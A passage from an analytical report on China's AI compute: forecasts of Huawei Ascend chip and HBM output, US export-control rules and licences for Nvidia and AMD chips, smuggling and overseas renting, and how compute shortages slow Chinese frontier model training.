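McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, forecasts Huawei's output in a median case and an aggressive one. *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026), by the Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES, counts accelerators from all Chinese companies.

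| Forecast for 2026 | Companies covered | Chips (million) | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Huawei | 1.5 | Under 4% of Nvidia's computing power |
| McGuire, median case | Huawei | 1.0 | Under 3% of Nvidia's computing power |
| McGuire, aggressive case | Huawei | 2.0 | About 4% of Nvidia's computing power |
| DIGITIMES | All Chinese companies | 2.12 | About 13% of the world market |

DIGITIMES attributes more than half of the Chinese total to Huawei, which is compatible with Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million. The 13% from DIGITIMES looks far more favourable to China than the other comparisons because it apparently counts chips regardless of speed, so a Chinese chip counts the same as a much faster American one.

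McGuire and Epoch AI disagree mainly about which chips Huawei will make. McGuire's forecast, written after Washington announced in December 2025 that it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, extends the higher public estimates of Huawei's 2025 output. It splits the 2026 total equally between 910Cs and 950s. Epoch AI estimates a higher total because half of the chips it counts are 950PRs, which use a substitute for HBM. Only 750,000 of its chips contain HBM, fewer than the million chips in McGuire's median case.

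Estimates for 2025 also disagree. The US Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, while people familiar with Huawei's plans spoke of 300,000 to 400,000. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could make up to 1.5 million dies but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked enough HBM. Epoch AI's later figure for Huawei is 800,000, the same as McGuire's aggressive assumption for the year. DIGITIMES expects 136% growth in 2026, which implies about 900,000 chips from all Chinese companies in 2025. These estimates differ about fourfold even though the year is over, which is a reason to treat any single forecast with caution.

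Huawei's rotating chairman said in September 2026 that the company had shipped more than 1,000 "supernodes", systems that link many AI chips, to over 370 customers, as reported in AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). These would hold about 384,000 chips if each were a 384-chip CloudMatrix, but the chairman did not say how large they were. The count also excludes the Ascend chips that Huawei sells in smaller servers.

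### Foreign dies and foreign memory

Huawei obtained large quantities of Taiwanese dies and South Korean memory for its 910C chips. According to McGuire, TSMC illicitly made nearly 3 million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and will make 430,000 more 910Cs in 2026. Each 910B uses one die and each 910C uses two, so if a fifth of packages fail, these chips would use about 3 million dies.

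TSMC could therefore have supplied the logic dies for nearly all of them. McGuire says SMIC may have made few or none of the dies in these chips. The arithmetic is consistent with that but does not prove it, because some of TSMC's dies may have been faulty and Huawei had already used others before late 2024.

Chinese companies also stockpiled foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), buying about 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes each before US controls took effect. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of them, or 166 million gigabytes. The chips Huawei made up to the end of 2025 required about 122 million gigabytes, including memory lost to failed packages. The remaining 45 million gigabytes are enough for 280,000 910Cs. Huawei also used smuggled memory in 2025, which saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 910Cs.

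Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. The 910Cs that depend on it make up more than a third of Huawei's computing output for the year, so Huawei has to replace them with chips that use Chinese HBM, smuggled HBM or no HBM. Chinese HBM alone would support about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028. That is not much more than Huawei's total output in 2026, and it would be only about 1% of Nvidia's output in 2028.

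Huawei seems to be counting mainly on foreign HBM for its next chip, the Ascend 960DT. According to Stan's summary of a report in The Information, Huawei has told some customers that the chip will mostly use memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. US rules bar both companies from selling this memory to China. Both say they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020.

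### Other Chinese chipmakers

Cambricon, Hygon, Alibaba's chip company T-Head and Baidu's chip company Kunlunxin also design accelerators. DIGITIMES's forecast implies that they and smaller companies will account for just under half of Chinese shipments, or at most about 1 million chips, in 2026. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80% of the computing power of Chinese-made chips. On that basis, all Chinese companies together would make about 1.1 million H100-equivalents this year.

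These companies face the same limits as Huawei. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) reports that Cambricon has raised the indicated price of its next chip by 20% to 30%, and that its latest sales fell short of expectations as chip supply tightened. These companies also compete with Huawei for China's limited output. Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM to fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as its rivals expand. If Cambricon or Alibaba makes more chips, Huawei may therefore make fewer Ascends, and China's total may change little.

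### The outlook to 2030

In September 2026 Huawei moved the launch of its Ascend 960DT forward by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027. The 960PR will follow in the third quarter. ABC News' *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026) gives 2028 for the Ascend 970 and 2029 for the 980. If the 960 performs arithmetic twice as fast as the 950, as Huawei promises, it will roughly match Nvidia's H100 on paper, about five years after that chip began shipping.

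Launching chips earlier does not mean Huawei can make more of them. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted at the same event that supply could not keep up with demand. One possible benefit is that the 960PR's output need not depend on CXMT's HBM, if Huawei gives the chip non-HBM memory like the 950PR's.

CXMT's expansion matters more than the launch dates. SemiAnalysis expects its HBM capacity to reach 55,000 wafers a month in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028, more than three times the level at the end of 2026. Epoch AI also expects yields to improve. It multiplies two ratios to calculate the gap between Nvidia and Huawei if Huawei relies only on Chinese HBM.

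| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei, using only Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | About 200 times | About 100 times |

Huawei gets much closer to Nvidia in memory, but Nvidia's chips improve so quickly that the overall gap only halves. The gap is smaller for work that depends on memory bandwidth, such as generating a language model's answers. Measured by the total memory bandwidth of the chips each company ships, Huawei reaches 3.2% of Nvidia's output in 2028, rather than about 1%.

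Smuggled memory could raise Huawei's output, but not enough to close the gap with Nvidia. Epoch AI calculated that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supplied to it, the memory would cost more than $40 billion and Huawei's output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Epoch AI also considered a deliberately optimistic case for 2030, in which Chinese factories start 2 million DRAM wafers a month, well above the 1.4 million in some forecasts, and use 30% of them for HBM. That would be 600,000 HBM wafers a month, 18 times as many as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make chips equivalent to 12 million to 18 million H100s a year. This would be at least 13 times its 2026 output, but only 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

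That calculation considers only memory. It assumes that Huawei would be making the Ascend 980, which would do eight times as much arithmetic as a 950, so 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents would be roughly 3 million to 4.5 million chips. SMIC's process will be nowhere near eight times as dense by then, so each chip would need far more silicon, and SMIC would have to expand its advanced lines greatly. Chinese production of advanced-node chips may not catch up with demand by then. *China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand* (Li, 2026) reports a forecast of 66% self-sufficiency by 2035.

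Huawei plans to get past SMIC's density limit with LogicFolding, which stacks one logic die on top of another. Huawei is starting with phone processors, which are small and run cool, and Epoch AI does not expect an Ascend chip to use the technique until 2030. Yield is one of the reasons. If 70% of phone dies work, about half of two-die stacks will work. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work, and about 1% of two-die stacks made from them.

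## What do US controls on Nvidia and AMD chips forbid, and how many still reach Chinese users?

US law bars the export of Nvidia's and AMD's best accelerators to China, but since January 2026 the US government has considered licences for weaker ones, including Nvidia's H200. By 11 May it had licensed 879,868 chips, but far fewer have arrived. Nvidia's revenue suggests that the company delivered fewer than 100,000 in the three months to late October, and in November it said it had stopped shipping them. Chinese companies also use smuggled chips and rent computing power in other countries, but estimates of both are rough.

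### The limits from 2022 to 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, released its first rule on AI chips on 7 October 2022. The rule restricted a chip only if it both reached 4,800 on the scale now called total processing performance (TPP) and had links that could exchange 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds, with a TPP of 4,992 and links of 600 gigabytes a second, but the A800 was legal to sell to China because its links ran at only 400 gigabytes a second.

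A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the test for links and relied on TPP and performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its dies in square millimetres. Without a density test, a company could get around a per-chip limit by selling several small, efficient chips in place of a large one.

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under these limits. Its TPP is 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which a chip of moderate density needed a licence. Chips with a density of 3.2 or more needed one at a TPP of 1,600, but the H20's density is only 2.9 because its die is as large as the H100's, at about 814 square millimetres. The H20 has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but 19% more memory bandwidth, so it is poor for training but good for generating a language model's answers.

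In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold separately from an accelerator. It applies to memory stacks that supply more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. A stack of HBM3E supplies about 1,200 gigabytes a second from about 110 square millimetres, which is more than five times the limit. The rule also covers memory that foreign companies, including Samsung and SK Hynix, make with American technology.

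California Insider's *Lawmakers Probe Trump Approval of Nvidia AI Chips Sales to China* reports that the Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025. The administration also halted sales of AMD's comparable MI308. This time it restricted the chips because of their memory and link bandwidth rather than their arithmetic speed. In July it promised to license the sales, and in August both companies agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from them. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, so Nvidia recovered little of its lost business.

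Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter to late April 2025, but their combined computing power was modest. At an assumed price of $13,000 each, that would be about 350,000 chips, which together would match the arithmetic speed of about 53,000 H100s.

### What the January 2026 rule allows

Before 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications to sell China chips like the H100 under a "presumption of denial", refusing them unless the applicant showed a strong reason for approval. After a 2025 summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) put the change into effect on 15 January. Officials now decide case by case on chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below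 6,500 gigabytes a second.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Under both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The MI325X is less than half a percent below the TPP limit, so officials probably set the limit with that chip in mind. The H200 has twice the TPP of Huawei's Ascend 950DT and 20% more memory bandwidth.

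For a chip under the limits, the exporter must also show that sales to China will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity from chips meant for American customers. The total computing power of each model sent to China may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to users in the United States since the model's launch. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to US users, it could send 500,000 to China. A chip sold only in China, as the H20 was, would have a cap of zero.

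An independent American laboratory must also test samples from every shipment, and must do so in the United States. Chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan therefore pass through America on their way to China. The US constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the government can charge a tariff when the chips enter the country. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes a 25% tariff on chips that fall within either of two narrow ranges of TPP and bandwidth, one covering the H200 and the other the MI325X. Chips for American data centres and several other domestic uses are exempt.

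### Conditions on military users

The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for a military or military-intelligence user or purpose, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. In US export law, "military user" covers the armed forces, national police, intelligence organisations and companies whose work supports military uses. No company on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, may take part in the deal.

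The January rule applies the same conditions to renting. A cloud company that buys the chips may not give a military user remote access to them, or to any algorithm trained on them. It also may not pass on the parameters of a model trained on the chips to a user the licence does not name, unless BIS agrees. The exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea, and describe how the buyer will screen its customers.

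These conditions depend heavily on what the buyer tells the exporter. BIS says it will routinely check buyers' statements but does not commit to a method. The Chinese military often buys through small intermediaries, so a seller may not know who the final user is. The rule's limits on sharing model parameters also do little to stop the Chinese military from obtaining open-weight models, the kind its units have asked for.

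### Chinese companies outside China

The January rule eased sales only to buyers in China and Macau, and only for chips shipped from the United States. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. Alibaba, for example, could apply for H200s in Hangzhou on easier terms than in Malaysia.

Exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, even if the buyer is in another country. BIS introduced this requirement on 17 November 2023. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration moved part of it into the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips. When the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the scheme, some exporters were unsure whether the older requirement still applied. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did, according to CM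 Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026). The guidance did not require legitimate data-centre operators to stop using chips they already had.

Chinese companies could still legally rent the use of restricted chips. A Singaporean company could buy H100s for a data centre in Malaysia and let a Chinese company use them over the internet. BIS had concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power remotely is not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). This was a minor point about scientific computing in 2009, but by 2025 it allowed Chinese companies to train models on chips that they could not legally import.

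### The November 2026 rule on renting

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of this route on 19 November 2026. The new rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on physical shipments, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and BIS only issued it.

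The rule still does not treat renting as an export. It restricts the chips according to how a data centre will use them. A supplier needs a licence to ship or transfer advanced chips, anywhere in the world, if it knows that the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. The H100's TPP is 15,832 before rounding, so the threshold is

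12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

or about 760 H100s. The number of H200s is the same, because their TPP is the same. It takes only 333 B200s to reach the threshold, fewer than Nvidia fits in five of its 72-chip racks.

A data centre just under the threshold could still be useful to a Chinese laboratory. Running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 760 H100s could do the calculations used to train DeepSeek-V3 in about four months, though training a larger model would take years.

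The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones, which share resources and balance work as one system, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). On a plain reading, ten unconnected sites could each provide Chinese customers with 750 H100s without a licence. Those 7,500 chips could run a trained model for many users but would be much less useful for training one large model.

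The control also applies after a chip is sold. An operator that bought chips for European customers needs a licence if it later uses them to serve Chinese customers above the threshold, even if it had no part in the original export. Operators that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence, so services that were running before the rule can continue for now. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legality of some earlier arrangements "contestable".

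Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt, according to Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). Officials may find this exemption hard to police, because an accelerator used to rank videos can also be used to train a language model at other times.

The same rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers more likely than most countries to pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but would need one to provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP there.

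### How many chips Washington has licensed

The licence figures were confidential until 19 November 2026, when Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish information from the applications. The committee announced the release in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Shepardson and Freifeld reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, had previously said, without elaborating, that the department gave Congress a list of H200 applications.

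Within six months, BIS approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, about a quarter of the 3,444,160 that companies had asked to send, according to CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The figures come from the government's own licensing records, so they are good evidence of what BIS allowed.

The requests probably exceeded what the January rule could have allowed. Under its cap of half of US shipments, China could receive 3.4 million chips only if American customers had received about 6.9 million of the same models. That is more than the 5.9 million chips of all kinds that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. Several sellers may also have applied to supply the same customer, which would make the requests higher than real demand.

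If all the approved chips were H200s, they would have as much computing power as about 880,000 H100s, which is also Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's entire 2026 output. The real total would differ because the licences include AMD chips, and an MI325X counts as 1.3 H100s while an H20 counts as 0.15.

The largest approval for a named buyer was 150,000 chips for the internet company Tencent and its subsidiaries, and Alibaba was approved for 75,000, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Tencent, Alibaba and two other approved buyers, Baidu and BYD, are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of companies it says have links to the Chinese military. The Pentagon added some of them only after their licences were approved.

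The approvals do not necessarily break the ban on military users. The Pentagon's list mainly restricts whom the Defense Department can do business with, and a company on it can still receive American chips. BIS applies its own definition, based on what the buyer does and how it will use the chips. The Pentagon and BIS can therefore reach different conclusions about the same company. Cloud providers like Alibaba and Tencent are hard to classify because they have so many customers.

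### How many licensed chips have arrived

A US export licence does not guarantee that chips reach Chinese buyers, because China can also block them. In January 2026, as the new US rule took effect, Chinese customs reportedly stopped clearing H200s. Officials also summoned Chinese technology companies and told them not to buy the chips unless necessary, according to press reports cited by Mayer Brown. Beijing has a reason to discourage these purchases, since Huawei or another domestic supplier might otherwise make the sale. But domestic suppliers cannot meet demand, so a complete ban would leave China's AI companies short of chips.

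Beijing later let some H200s in, though by August the press was still reporting only small deliveries. The best evidence of the total comes from Nvidia's accounts. Colette Kress, then the company's interim chief executive, told investors on 17 November that in the quarter to 25 October it had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200 (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

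Nvidia did not give the number of chips. At an assumed price of $25,000 to $35,000 per H200, $2.4 billion in revenue would equal about 69,000 to 96,000 chips. That is 8% to 11% of the chips BIS had licensed, and about as much computing power as Huawei produces in a month or slightly more. The number would be lower if Nvidia sold some of the chips in complete servers. Northwestern Polytechnical University paid about $65,000 each for the H200s it bought in October, roughly double the assumed price, which suggests that supply inside China was still short.

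Kress also said that Nvidia was no longer shipping these products to China. The company left them out of its sales forecast for the next quarter, as *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) also reported. Kress gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent. The US government, the Chinese government or a lack of orders could each have caused it. The licences do not explain it, since most of the approved chips had apparently not been delivered.

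These figures leave out AMD, which reported about $390 million of MI308 sales to China in the last quarter of 2025. The House committee's figures cover approvals rather than deliveries, so they do not show how many of AMD's faster MI325X chips have reached Chinese buyers.

### Smuggled chips

A smuggler usually sets up or hires a company outside China, which orders servers and lies about who will use them. The company then sends them to China, often through another country and under a false description. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) mentions the case. At $30,000 a chip, $160 million would buy about 5,300 chips, though some never reached China.

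Court cases cover only the smuggling that investigators discover, so researchers and journalists have tried to estimate the rest. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. It relied on sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people involved in the trade. At about $60,000 a chip, a plausible black-market price, $1 billion would buy about 17,000 chips, or about 67,000 a year at the same rate.

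The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the evidence is fragmentary. The Financial Times figure is a minimum based on sales its reporters could trace, so a yearly rate of 67,000 is compatible with the think tank's median. Together, the two estimates suggest that smugglers bring in at least tens of thousands of chips a year, and possibly many more.

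Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, could account for a large share of the chips reaching Chinese users. It bought many Nvidia chips for data centres in Southeast Asia, and US officials suspect it of passing some on to China. A headline in The Information links more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China with Jensen Huang's ties to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. At $35,000 a chip, $7 billion would buy 200,000 chips. The headline does not distinguish chips that entered China from chips that served Chinese customers in other countries, a use that was generally legal at the time.

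*Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting the company's AI chips. Nvidia has a commercial interest in playing smuggling down, so his admission is stronger evidence than the same statement from a critic of the company would be, though it does not help much in estimating how many chips are smuggled.

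Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, though Megaspeed had blocked some attempts to inspect shipments, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The Justice Department is also investigating. Senators from both parties attacked the company's conduct. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, also asked why the government had allowed it (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

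Smuggled chips are also less useful to their owners than legal ones. Nvidia does not service them, and a buyer who relies on several smugglers may end up with a mix of models that is hard to combine in one large cluster. But independent workshops in Shenzhen repair banned chips, and these problems matter little to a buyer who needs only a few servers.

### Rented chips

Chinese companies can rent chips abroad that no licence would allow into China. In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal traced about 2,300 Blackwell chips to a data centre in Jakarta that was to serve INF Tech, a Shanghai company. An Indonesian telecoms company had bought the servers. If each chip has the TPP of a B200, together they have a TPP of about 83 million, equal to about 5,200 H100s and nearly seven times the threshold that BIS set a year later. The arrangement appears to have been legal.

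Such deals show that renting can provide thousands of advanced chips at once, but there is no reliable public total. BIS did not say how much computing power Chinese companies were renting when it announced the November rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). Nvidia's sales to Southeast Asia do not measure it either, because the data centres there also serve American and local customers. Estimating it would require the operators' records of who uses which chips and for how long.

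Better figures may come from licence applications. Operators must apply by February if they want to keep serving Chinese companies above the threshold, and BIS should learn from the applications roughly how much they rent out. Those figures will be confidential unless Congress publishes them, as it did with the chip licences.

### The channels compared

The table shows the position in early December 2026. The sizes cannot be added together, because they cover different periods and some chips may appear under more than one heading. Megaspeed's chips, for example, could count as smuggled, rented or both.

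| Channel | Legal status | Estimated size | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20s bought before the April 2025 halt | Legal when sold | About 350,000 chips in one quarter, equal to 53,000 H100s | Moderate: Nvidia reported the revenue, but the price is an assumption |
| H200s and similar chips bought in China | Legal with a US licence, but Nvidia has stopped shipping | 879,868 chips licensed; about 69,000 to 96,000 delivered by Nvidia in the quarter to 25 October | High for licences, moderate for deliveries |
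| Chips bought by Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad | Needs a licence, which BIS normally refuses | Unknown | Low |
| Smuggled chips | Illegal | 10,000 to several hundred thousand in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000 | Low for the number; high that smuggling occurs |
| Renting abroad, up to 12 million TPP per data centre | Generally legal for non-military users | Unknown | Low |
| Renting abroad, above 12 million TPP | Generally legal before 19 November 2026; now needs a licence, with a 90-day grace period for existing services | Total unknown; one deal equalled about 5,200 H100s | Low for the total, moderate for the single deal |

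## How does a shortage of computing power constrain frontier training in China?

A laboratory short of chips has to train a smaller model or wait longer for a large one. It can also test fewer ideas beforehand, because experiments run on the same chips. Two of China's best-known AI start-ups together spend less than a tenth as much on computing as the American company Anthropic. Yet on broad tests, the best Chinese models are only about seven or eight months behind the best American ones. Efficient methods and training on the outputs of American models explain part of this.

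### The arithmetic of a training run

The number of operations needed to train a language model is roughly

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of active parameters (those the model uses for each token) and D is the number of tokens it trains on. For each token, every active parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the software works out the correction. The training time in seconds is then

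time = C ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would use about 150 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 needed. A model with 1 trillion active parameters would reach that total after training on 83 trillion tokens. To finish in 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the chips would together have to perform 6.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.

| Chip | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Assumed utilisation | Chips needed for a 90-day run |
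|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 35% | 82,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 35% | 186,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 752 | 25% | 342,000 |

The peak speeds come from Blablová and Rahman. Some other sources put the 910C's peak at about 780 trillion operations per second, which would lower the number of chips needed from 342,000 to 330,000. The assumed utilisation matters more. It is lower for the 910C because Huawei's links are slower and its software is less mature, but at 35% the run would need only 244,000 chips. Even 342,000 is about four-fifths of the 910Cs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

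A laboratory with 20,000 H100s would need more than two years for the same run, and the model's design would be out of date by the end. In 90 days, it could train a model with about a ninth of the computation. The H200s that Nvidia delivered to China in the quarter to October could do the full run in six to eight months, but only if one laboratory had all of them in one cluster.

Money also limits training. The run takes about 400 million H100-hours. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that a similar Nvidia chip rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, which would put the cost at $600 million to $1.2 billion. They also assume 15% to 35% utilisation for this kind of training, so 35% is optimistic for a company with weaker links between its chips. In April 2026 testimony to a US congressional committee, the researcher Kyle Chan attributed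 Chinese start-ups' shortage of computing power to both export controls and limited capital.

### Experiments, reinforcement learning and customers

The final training run, which produces the model a company releases, uses only a small part of the company's research computing. Denain and Wu estimated this share for three companies. For two of them, the Chinese start-ups MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), they took research spending from stock-market filings and worked out the cost of the final runs from the models' estimated training computation.

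| Company | Period | Research computing spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

These estimates have wide margins of error. MiniMax's share falls to 12.2% without its video models, whose training cost is especially uncertain. But if final runs use 10% to 20% of research computing, a company would need a research computing budget of $3 billion to $12 billion to do the run in the example.

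Much of the rest goes to experiments. Before committing to a design, a laboratory might test it at 1% of full scale. For the example run, one test would take 5 × 10²⁴ operations, more than DeepSeek-V3's entire training. A laboratory with enough computing power for 50 of these tests can compare many designs, while one with a tenth as much can run only five and may miss the best one.

Laboratories also use existing models to write synthetic training data, and they improve new models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Both require generating a lot of text, which leaves the chips' arithmetic units idle while data is fetched from memory. A calculation takes seven times as many chip-hours at 5% utilisation as at 35%.

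Serving customers also takes computing power. Processing a token for a user takes about a third as much arithmetic as training on it, because the model is not being corrected. Serving 44 trillion tokens with DeepSeek-V3, three times as many as it trained on, therefore takes as much arithmetic as its training did. A service that handled a trillion tokens a day would do that in about six weeks. A company with a successful model therefore has fewer chips for training the next one, unless it turns customers away.

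### What Chinese laboratories report

When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it told customers that a shortage of high-end computing power was restricting the service for V4-Pro, the larger version, and that the price should fall once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems shipped in volume. The notice is strong evidence of a shortage, since DeepSeek had little to gain by admitting one to its customers. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) translates the notice, along with a report by the Chinese outlet 36Kr that DeepSeek had postponed training a model to generate images and other media, mainly because it lacked computing power and cash.

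Justin Lin, then a leader of Alibaba's Qwen team, said at a conference in January 2026 that OpenAI could devote huge amounts of computing power to next-generation research, while at Qwen "just meeting delivery demands consumes most of our resources".

The start-ups depend heavily on computing power that others own, according to company filings. Z.ai spent 1.145 billion yuan on it in the first half of 2025, about 70% of its research budget and six times its revenue, according to figures from China Innovation Watch. MiniMax has no training clusters of its own, according to ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, which cites the company's prospectus. The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres could therefore hurt such companies quickly if the chips they rent are abroad.

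Several releases have already slipped. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. People familiar with the matter said the rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, would then arrive in mid-2027, according to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026).

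Tencent also said in November that its next model would be late, and Alibaba said that its cloud business would grow more slowly until 2028. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) repeats a claim that the latest restrictions also caused Z.ai's delay. The restrictions cannot fully explain that delay, because they took effect only on 19 November, when Z.ai's GLM-5.5 should have been nearly ready. One of The Business Times' sources said that American companies' defences against copying had already delayed the model.

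### How much computing power each side has

Few laboratories disclose how many chips they have, so spending is the best public guide. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Epoch AI cites press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models, while the two Chinese companies spent $357 million on research computing over roughly the same period.

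MiniMax and Z.ai are start-ups, however, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent can afford far more computing power. US officials approved sales of up to 150,000 advanced chips to Tencent alone. If Nvidia delivered the full 150,000 as H200s, Tencent would have about four-fifths as many chips as in the H100 example.

National totals show a smaller gap. A researcher who tracks AI chips, quoted by EconoTimes, estimated that the United States has about 70% of the world's AI computing power and China 10%. The Chinese total is split roughly equally among Chinese-made chips, Nvidia and similar chips that entered legally, and smuggled ones. It excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and the smuggled portion is especially uncertain.

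China also spreads its chips over many companies. Blablová and Rahman calculated that the 400,000 Ascends Huawei hoped to make in 2025 could in theory perform 10²⁸ operations in a year. At 25% utilisation, they could complete five runs of the size in the example. But dozens of developers share the chips and use many to serve customers, so perhaps no single company has enough for even one such run.

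### How far behind Chinese models are

Researchers measure the gap in months by testing a Chinese model and finding when an American model first performed equally well. Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, used a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability score θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

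p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

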